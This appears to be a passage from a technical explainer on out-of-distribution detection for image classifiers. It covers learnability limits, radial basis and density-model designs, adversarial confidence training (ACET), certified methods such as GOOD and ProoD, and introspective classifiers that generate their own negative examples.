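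If the real and outlier sources can overlap freely, outlier detection isn't learnable. It can also fail when they never overlap. For example, an unusual 7 that isn't among the training examples might occasionally come from the real source, or it might come only from the outlier source. The training examples could be the same in both cases, so the learner must give the same answer, which will be wrong in one of them.

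For sources that never overlap, Fang and colleagues prove that a large enough fully connected network can learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, since the number of possible images, 10¹⁸⁸⁸, is finite. But the proof guarantees success only as the training set grows without limit. For example, a rule that memorises the training images and rejects everything else eventually succeeds. If the real source spreads its probability over a large part of the input space, this rule needs a number of examples comparable to the number of images in that part before it accepts most real images.

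Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection is impossible in general for continuous inputs, even if the rate of learning can differ from one situation to another and the sources of normal and outlier inputs never overlap. When half of the test inputs are outliers, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below 25%, compared with 50% for giving every input the same answer. Their proof also refutes Fang and colleagues' conjecture that detection is learnable whenever a set of rules simple enough for ordinary supervised learning contains a perfect one.

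Outliers far from real inputs are easier to detect. If every outlier is more than a known distance τ from all possible real inputs, the learner can accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. This rule never accepts an outlier, and it rejects fewer real inputs as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is possible for non-overlapping sources if the density of one changes gradually enough, because little probability can then lie close to the border between them.

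The far-outlier rule is difficult to apply because it needs so many examples. Suppose real images vary in k independent ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rule accepts anything within 0.1 of a training example on every scale. Each example covers an interval of 0.2 on each scale, so covering all real images takes at least 5ᵏ examples. That is about 10 million for k = 10 and 95 trillion for k = 20. With fewer examples, the rule is still safe but rejects many real images.

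These theorems assume training without negative examples, and Garov and Chaudhuri explicitly exclude outlier exposure. The reasoning about the unusual 7 still applies if the negative examples come from a fixed source that never produces that 7, because the examples then look the same in both situations. Negative examples help when they resemble the outliers that arrive later, but training can't verify that resemblance.

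In an extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues prove similar limits for AUROC and conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work in every setting. A detector may still work well in a particular setting. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may do well because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, and because the test examples are average rather than worst cases.

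### Designs that don't depend on coverage

A developer can instead choose a design that rejects distant inputs by default, like estimate B in the earlier example, though each such design has a drawback.

**Radial basis units** respond only near their centres. Hein and colleagues calculated how far an input must be from the training data before a network of these units becomes undecided. Each training example x_l is a centre, with a response of exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), and each logit is a weighted sum of the responses. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest centre, and let W be the largest total difference between two classes' weights. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

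$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln\left(\frac{W}{\ln(1 + K\epsilon)}\right).$$

With ten classes, W = 100, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the distance is about 8.3. At that distance or beyond, the network gives each of the ten classes a probability between 9% and 11%. But a training digit with 69 of its black pixels turned white is still slightly too close for the guarantee. Raising γ to 1 reduces the distance to 2.6, which changing seven pixels from black to white is enough to reach. Many new handwritten digits probably differ from every training digit by at least that much, so the network would be undecided about them too. Goodfellow and colleagues' RBF network had a related weakness, with low confidence even on real digits.

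A decision region is closed if it has a boundary on every side. Gori and Scarselli (1998), in *Are multilayer perceptrons adequate for pattern recognition and verification?*, proved that a network of sigmoid units cannot form a closed region around a typical cluster of data if it has no more hidden units than inputs. The reason is easiest to see when there are fewer hidden units than inputs. With 784 pixels and 700 hidden units in the first layer, there are at least 84 independent directions in which a change to the image leaves all 700 weighted sums the same. Moving a digit in any of these directions doesn't change the output, even if the digit becomes unrecognizable.

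When a network has more hidden units than inputs, the regions can be closed, but Gori and Scarselli proved that checking whether they are closed is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every network. They concluded that such networks are unsuitable where rejection must be reliable.

Scarselli recommends autoencoders for these tasks. An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and the system rejects inputs with a large reconstruction error. The region it accepts is always bounded. With sigmoid hidden units, for example, the output can't grow beyond a certain size, so the error on a large enough input must be large. However, the set of all valid images is also bounded, so an autoencoder could accept every one of them and its accepted region would still be bounded. A developer therefore still has to test how tightly that region fits the real data.

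**Density models** can override a ReLU network far from the data. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, developed a method of this kind that provably gives low confidence there. The principle follows from the uniform target's ideal output, which gives the class probabilities a weight of p(i|x) and gives the remaining weight to 1/K. If p(i|x) comes from explicit density models and falls to zero far away, confidence must fall to 1/K, even if the ReLU network's own confidence is 100%. Take a single input value, with a bell curve of standard deviation 1 as the model of real data and one of standard deviation 2 as the model of outliers. Both have the same centre and equal shares. With ten classes and a ReLU network that is always certain, the results are:

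| Distance from the centre | p(i\|x) | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 10.4% |

This works only because the outlier model is wider. If the in-distribution model were wider instead, p(i|x) would approach 1 far from the training data, and the network's false confidence would remain. The guarantee also doesn't cover meaningless images that the density models place near the real data, and density models can be badly wrong about images, as PixelCNN++ was with house numbers.

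In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) train a network to have low confidence on every image within a set distance of an outlier, not just on the outlier itself. To obtain a guarantee, they use interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of possible values through each layer. For example, if a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂ and each input can change by up to 0.1, the result can change by up to 0.3. Repeating this calculation through the network gives an upper limit on its confidence for all images within that distance.

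The ranges usually become wider than necessary as they pass through the layers, so the limit may be too high to be useful even when the true confidence is low. Each certificate also covers very little of the space. For a 28-by-28 image, a neighbourhood within 0.1 of each pixel's value contains at most one part in 10⁵⁴⁸ of the space. Certifying the whole space one neighbourhood at a time is therefore impossible, and outside the certified neighbourhoods the developer again depends on how the network generalizes.

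## Searching for the worst negative examples during training

Certifying a neighbourhood around each outlier is difficult. A simpler option is to search the neighbourhood for the image that the network classifies with the highest confidence, then train the network to give that image low confidence. The search runs again at every training step with the network's latest weights, so each negative example targets a current weakness. The search finds a worst-case negative example, or an approximation to one if it misses the true maximum.

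### One step of ACET

Hein and colleagues developed this method as adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET). Its loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{real}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{noise}}\left[\max_{\lVert u - z \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \max_k \log p_k(u)\right].$$

The condition on u is that no pixel may differ from the corresponding pixel in the noise image z by more than ε, which was 0.3 in all their experiments. The images that satisfy it form a "ball" around z. Without the search, u equals z, which is the plain noise training that failed on CIFAR-10 when a search followed the training.

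A training step has three parts:

1. The program takes a batch of real images and makes an equal number of noise images. Half of these start as uniform noise and half as training images with shuffled pixels. It then blurs them all and stretches them back to full contrast.
2. For each noise image, it works out how each pixel should change to raise the confidence, and moves the pixels by 0.0075 in those directions. It pulls back any pixel that has left the ball or the valid range, and repeats this 40 times.
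3. It updates the weights to lower the confidence on the images the search found, and to raise the probability of the correct class on the real images.

The earlier linear score has 784 weights of average size 0.05. If the network is completely undecided at z, moving every pixel by 0.3 in the right direction raises one class's score by about 11.8 and its confidence from 10% to 99.99%. Training on z alone doesn't penalise this, but searching the ball around z does. To keep confidence below 20% everywhere in the ball, the average weight size would have to shrink to about 0.0034. ACET therefore makes the network's scores barely respond to pixel changes around noise.

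Using log confidence as the penalty gives the weakest gradient where the search has been most successful. The derivative for the top logit is 1 − p, whereas the uniform target gives p − 1/K. In the earlier example of static with a logit gap of 6, these are 0.022 and 0.878. At a gap of 10, the ACET derivative is only 0.0004. This matters less when training starts from random weights, since the network is then trained on the searched noise before it has become confident about it. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that the two penalties usually differ little in practice when there is no search.

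### Results and cost

Hein and colleagues tested their networks with 200 search steps, five times as many as in training. The table shows mean confidence on noise after this search.

| Real data | Lowest possible | Ordinary training | Noise training | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 100% | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| House numbers | 10% | 100% | 94.6% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
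| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 100% | 98.5% | 1.3% |

ACET solved the problem on the three datasets where noise training had failed. Error rates on real images hardly changed, and on CIFAR-10 they fell from 8.9% to 8.4%.

The benefit for other unfamiliar images was uneven. The house-number classifier's mean confidence on photographs of classrooms was 72% with ordinary training, 36% with noise training and 15% with ACET. But the CIFAR-10 classifier's mean confidence on CIFAR-100 images was 76% with all three methods, probably because no image close to blurred noise resembles an unfamiliar animal.

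Hein and colleagues give no training times, but counting passes through the network gives a rough idea. Ordinary training needs one forward and backward pass per real image. ACET also needs 40 passes to search from the accompanying noise image and one to train on the result, for a total of 42. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) judged that this kind of training takes too much computation at ImageNet's resolution in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*.

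### How this differs from retraining in rounds

When Nguyen and colleagues retrained their digit reader, they trained each network on a fixed set of fooling images and searched for more only after training had finished. The last of the 15 networks had 19,000 of these images. ACET instead searches for new negatives at every training step and uses each one once, which comes to about six million images over 100 passes through 60,000 digits. The network therefore can't memorise them, and if it becomes confident about a new pattern near noise, the search soon finds that pattern.

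However, ACET's search covers a much smaller region. The evolutionary search could produce any pattern that its encoding can represent, while ACET changes each pixel of a blurred noise image by at most 0.3. It could reach sharp black and white stripes only from noise that was already at most 0.3 at every black pixel and at least 0.7 at every white one. Outside that region, protection again depends on how the network generalizes.

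A network trained on searched noise can still be confident about other meaningless images. In Hein and colleagues' test with scaled-up noise, the ACET network for house numbers needed a median factor of about 50, which makes nearly all the values in the valid image equal to 1. The network gave 50.2% of these almost white images a confidence above 95%, although its mean confidence on searched noise was only 10.1%. The ACET networks for digits and CIFAR-100 never gave such images a confidence above 95%.

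The region depends on the starting images, so a developer can move it by choosing different images. *RODEO* (2025) generates outliers close to the real data, for instance by using text prompts with negative adjectives to alter brain scans. It combines these outliers with adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that a search has altered to cause errors.

### Stronger searches

ACET also works with photographs as its starting images. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 with web photographs as outliers and a radius of 0.01, which limits the search to changes that people can hardly see. They tested it with a 500-step search from each of five starting points, and with images that had fooled other networks. On CIFAR-100 images, this search lowered AUROC from 92.4% to 11.0% for outlier exposure, but only from 90.7% to 74.5% for ACET.

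A year later, Meinke and colleagues retrained ACET with the same radius and found that AUROC on CIFAR-100 images after a search was 4.0%. Their explanation is that these networks are hard to attack properly because training makes their output flat around outliers. Where the output is completely flat, the gradient is zero, so a search that follows the gradient cannot move. The network then looks safe even if its confidence is high elsewhere in the ball.

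They dealt with this by combining several searches, including one that used no gradients and made up to 5,000 queries, and others that started from random points in the ball or from a lower-contrast version of the image. The retrained network also had a different design and different training outliers, so the drop from 74.5% to 4.0% isn't due to the search alone. Meinke and colleagues also report that ACET training is inconsistent and sometimes gives almost no protection. They found the same with ATOM, another method that trains on searched outliers, although one ATOM network for CIFAR-100 withstood their searches fairly well. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 images was still 50.3%, but it classified 68.3% of real photographs correctly, compared with 77.4% for ordinary training.

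A test can also miss weaknesses by searching for the wrong thing. *TriScore* (2026) proposes adding a detector to a finished classifier, with no training on negative examples. When the search was designed only to make one network, Swin-T, give a wrong label, 16.3% of the inputs ended up both mislabelled and undetected. When it was also designed to fool the detector, the figure was 99.3%. Across four networks, the best searches reached 86% to 99%. These results are not direct evidence about ACET, but they are a good reason to attack whichever score the system uses to reject images.

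Adversarial training is demanding, so some researchers have looked for protection without it. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, score many slightly noisy copies of an image and take the median. They then raise the score if the image already looks familiar and the copies' scores agree closely, since scores for outliers tend to vary more. The method improves on earlier detectors by up to 40 AUROC points under attack. It is also meant to resist searches that make a real image look like an outlier, which ACET doesn't train against. The researchers expect it to be robust partly because the score is calculated without gradients, but this is a weak reason by itself, since an attacker can estimate gradients by averaging over noisy copies.

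### Certified low confidence

Certified training replaces the search with a calculation that covers the whole ball. Bitterwolf and colleagues call their method GOOD, for guaranteed out-of-distribution detection. It uses interval bound propagation to find an upper limit D on the gap between any two logits, for all images in the ball around an outlier. With ten classes, a D of 0.5 guarantees that confidence is at most 15.5%. Training then minimises

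$$\log\left(\frac{D^2}{2} + 1\right).$$

The logarithm keeps the penalty from overwhelming the loss on real images early in training, when D can be very large. If D is 1,000, the penalty is 13 with the logarithm and 500,000 without it.

GOOD worked best when the outliers looked very different from the real data. For a house-number classifier and a radius of 0.03, the guaranteed AUROC was at least 97.3% on all four sets of test outliers, and accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.5% for the ordinary network. For a digit classifier and a radius of 0.3, the guaranteed AUROC was 99.4% on greyscale photographs but only 3.3% on handwritten letters. The digit classifier's mean confidence on unaltered letters was still only 27%, compared with 75% for ACET and 92% for ordinary training.

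On CIFAR-10, the guarantee made ordinary detection worse. With CIFAR-100 as the test outliers, AUROC without an attack was 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for the ordinary network, and the guaranteed AUROC was 54.2%. One cause is that the training outliers included some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, so the network could satisfy the loss only by also becoming less confident about real photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore applied the guarantee only to the easiest 80% of outliers in each batch. This raised AUROC without an attack to 85.6% and lowered the guaranteed AUROC to 42.3%. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, the resulting network's confidence is provably below 22.7% on every image within 0.01 of it.

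GOOD also restricts the network's design, because the calculated ranges become too wide in deep networks. Meinke and colleagues' method, ProoD, avoids this by certifying a separate, shallow network that estimates only p(i|x), the probability that an image is in-distribution. They use the formula for the uniform target's ideal output to combine this network with an ordinary deep classifier.

Even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain of a class, confidence can't exceed p(i|x) + (1 − p(i|x))/K. With ten classes, if the shallow network guarantees that p(i|x) is at most 0.2 throughout a ball, confidence there is at most 28%.

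The shallow network often gives real images a low p(i|x) too, so Meinke and colleagues add a constant to its logit before they train the classifier. For CIFAR-10 they chose 3, which multiplies the odds of being in-distribution by about 20. In the example, this would raise the limit on p(i|x) from 0.2 to 0.83 and the limit on confidence from 28% to 85%. A larger constant improves ordinary detection but weakens the guarantee.

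The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the test outliers and a search radius of 0.01. The second-to-last column gives the AUROC after the combined searches, and the last column gives the lowest AUROC that any search within that radius could produce.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | After search | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
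| ACET | 93.4% | 99.3% | 4.6% | 0% |
| ATOM | 93.6% | 94.4% | 24.1% | 0% |
| GOOD, easiest 80% | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

ProoD gives a guarantee with almost no loss of accuracy or ordinary detection, and its last two figures are so close that a better search would barely change the result. But an AUROC of 53% is about the same as guessing. The guarantee stops an attacker from making outliers look consistently more familiar than real photographs, but the detector is still not useful under attack. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that neither ProoD nor any other method at the time could give a useful guarantee on FPR95.

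The guarantees were weaker still for CIFAR-100, at 17% to 23% on photographs and house numbers. For smooth noise, the test closest to a meaningless pattern, the guaranteed AUROC was 38% with CIFAR-10 and 9% with CIFAR-100. The shallow network's training outliers were all photographs, and it rejected smooth noise poorly even without an attack. ProoD did better with larger photographs of nine types of animal, with a guaranteed AUROC of 57.5% for flowers, 67.4% for aircraft and 65.7% for cars.

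ProoD also has a guarantee for inputs very far from the data, where ordinary ReLU networks become more confident. The shallow network's last layer has only negative weights, and the activations fed into it can't be negative. As those activations grow, p(i|x) falls to zero and confidence falls to 1/K.

### The classifier's own samples as negatives

ACET limits its search to a ball, so the results still look like noise. If the search is unrestricted and training continues long enough, the images it finds might begin to resemble the real data. In *Learning Generative Models via Discriminative Approaches*, Tu (2007) used this idea to turn classifiers into image generators. His method can start with only real examples and gradually generate its own negatives.

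Jin, Lazarow and Tu (2017), in *Introspective Classification with Convolutional Nets*, adapted the method to modern networks. For a single real class and equal numbers of real and negative examples, Bayes' rule gives

$$p^+(x) = \frac{q(+|x)}{q(-|x)}\,p^-(x),$$

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the densities of real and negative images, and q is an ideal classifier's output. The fraction is the odds that x is real. A classifier that knows these odds can therefore convert the distribution of negatives into the distribution of real images.

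The method starts with Gaussian noise as its reference distribution and repeats two steps. First it makes new images by starting from noise and following the gradient to raise the classifier's logit for "real." This is essentially a search for fooling images. It then adds these images to the negatives, keeps all the old ones, and continues training. If sampling were exact, the new images in round t would have the density

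$$p_t^-(x) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\,\frac{q_t(+|x)}{q_t(-|x)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x),$$

where Z_t makes the total probability one.

In this invented example, the reference contains 0.1% digits, 9.9% stroke fragments and 90% static, and all the real images are digits. The odds are relative to those for static.

| Classifier | Odds for digits | Odds for fragments | Digits | Fragments | Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
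| None | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 9.9% | 90.0% |
| First | 100 | 100 | 0.9% | 90.8% | 8.3% |
| Second | 10,000 | 100 | 48.1% | 47.6% | 4.3% |
| Third | 1,000,000 | 100 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The first classifier has learned to reject only static, so most of its samples are fragments. The second classifier learns from these samples to reject fragments, and by the third classifier, nearly all the samples are digits.

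### What the convergence proof assumes

Jin and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the real images to the samples never increases, provided that each classifier improves on the last. Writing f_t for the classifier's logit, the decrease in one round is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^+}\left[f_{t+1}(x) - f_t(x)\right] - \log \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_t^-}\left[e^{f_{t+1}(x) - f_t(x)}\right].$$

"Improves" here means the average logit on real images doesn't fall, and the factor by which the odds on the previous samples are multiplied averages at most one. If the logit rises by 0.5 on every real image and falls by 1 on every previous sample, the divergence falls by 1.5.

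Jin and colleagues conclude that the samples converge to the real distribution, but a divergence that never increases does not guarantee this. It could level off above zero if the classifier stopped finding differences between samples and real images. The proof also assumes exact sampling, while a gradient search gives only approximate samples.

The classifier has the same role as the discriminator in a GAN. For an ideal discriminator with output D(x), D(x) / (1 − D(x)) also estimates the ratio of the density of real images to that of generated images. A GAN trains a separate generator to raise D(x), whereas the introspective method changes the pixels directly. Some GANs give the discriminator K classes for real images and one for generated images. The class for generated images is a garbage class whose negative examples keep changing.

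The comparison also shows why the loop must eventually stop. If the samples matched the real images perfectly, the best possible discriminator would output one half for both. A classifier that kept training on such samples as negatives would learn to reject good digits. To avoid this, Jin and colleagues suggest using validation images to decide when to stop.

Their multi-class version has no garbage class. Samples made to look like a 3 are negatives only for the digit 3, and the extra loss log(1 + e^(z₃)) lowers that digit's logit. The method reduced the error rate on CIFAR-10 slightly, from 7.06% to 6.70% with the usual data augmentation. Training took about twice as long as usual, which is probably much less time than ACET needs.

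### Whether fooling images disappear

If every high-scoring image were recognizable, no fooling images would remain. In Jin and colleagues' digit experiment, the samples looked more like the training digits as the rounds went on. Lazarow, Jin and Tu (2017) produced recognizable textures, faces and house numbers in *Introspective Generative Modeling*. By contrast, the 15 rounds on MNIST continued to produce unrecognizable images.

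A long series of classifiers, however, produced better pictures than a single one. Lazarow and colleagues used 60 to 200, and each sample had to pass them one after another. In their basic algorithm, each classifier trains against only the latest negatives, so the last one might accept static that the first would have rejected. *Wasserstein Introspective Neural Networks* (2017) notes that earlier versions typically needed 10 to 60 networks for good results.

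Recognizable samples are also weak evidence about the worst case. The convergence result uses a divergence that averages over real images, so it barely penalises a small share of meaningless samples. In the example above, 1.1% of the third classifier's samples are still fragments or static, but the divergence is only about 0.01 if the digits have the right proportions. The other 98.9% don't matter to someone searching for high-scoring static. The samples also all came from gradient searches that began with noise, so another method, such as CPPN evolution, might find patterns that these searches miss.

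Jin and colleagues did run a new attack against their trained digit classifier, but it altered real digits instead of making meaningless images. A single gradient step that changed pixels by up to 0.125 fooled the ordinary network on 5,111 of the 10,000 test digits and the introspective one on 2,679. The introspective network resisted the attack better, but was still fooled on more than a quarter of the digits.

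According to *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022), adversarial training on real images also lets a classifier generate images through the same gradient search that an attacker would use. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) compares adversarial training with the training of energy-based models. These models generate samples by moving towards low energy, then use them as negatives, with training raising the energy of the samples and lowering that of real images.

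Such a model can resist attacks without being a good classifier. *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019) describes a model that withstood large changes to CIFAR-10 photographs better than a leading adversarially trained network, even though its training included no attacks. But it labelled only 49.6% of unaltered photographs correctly.
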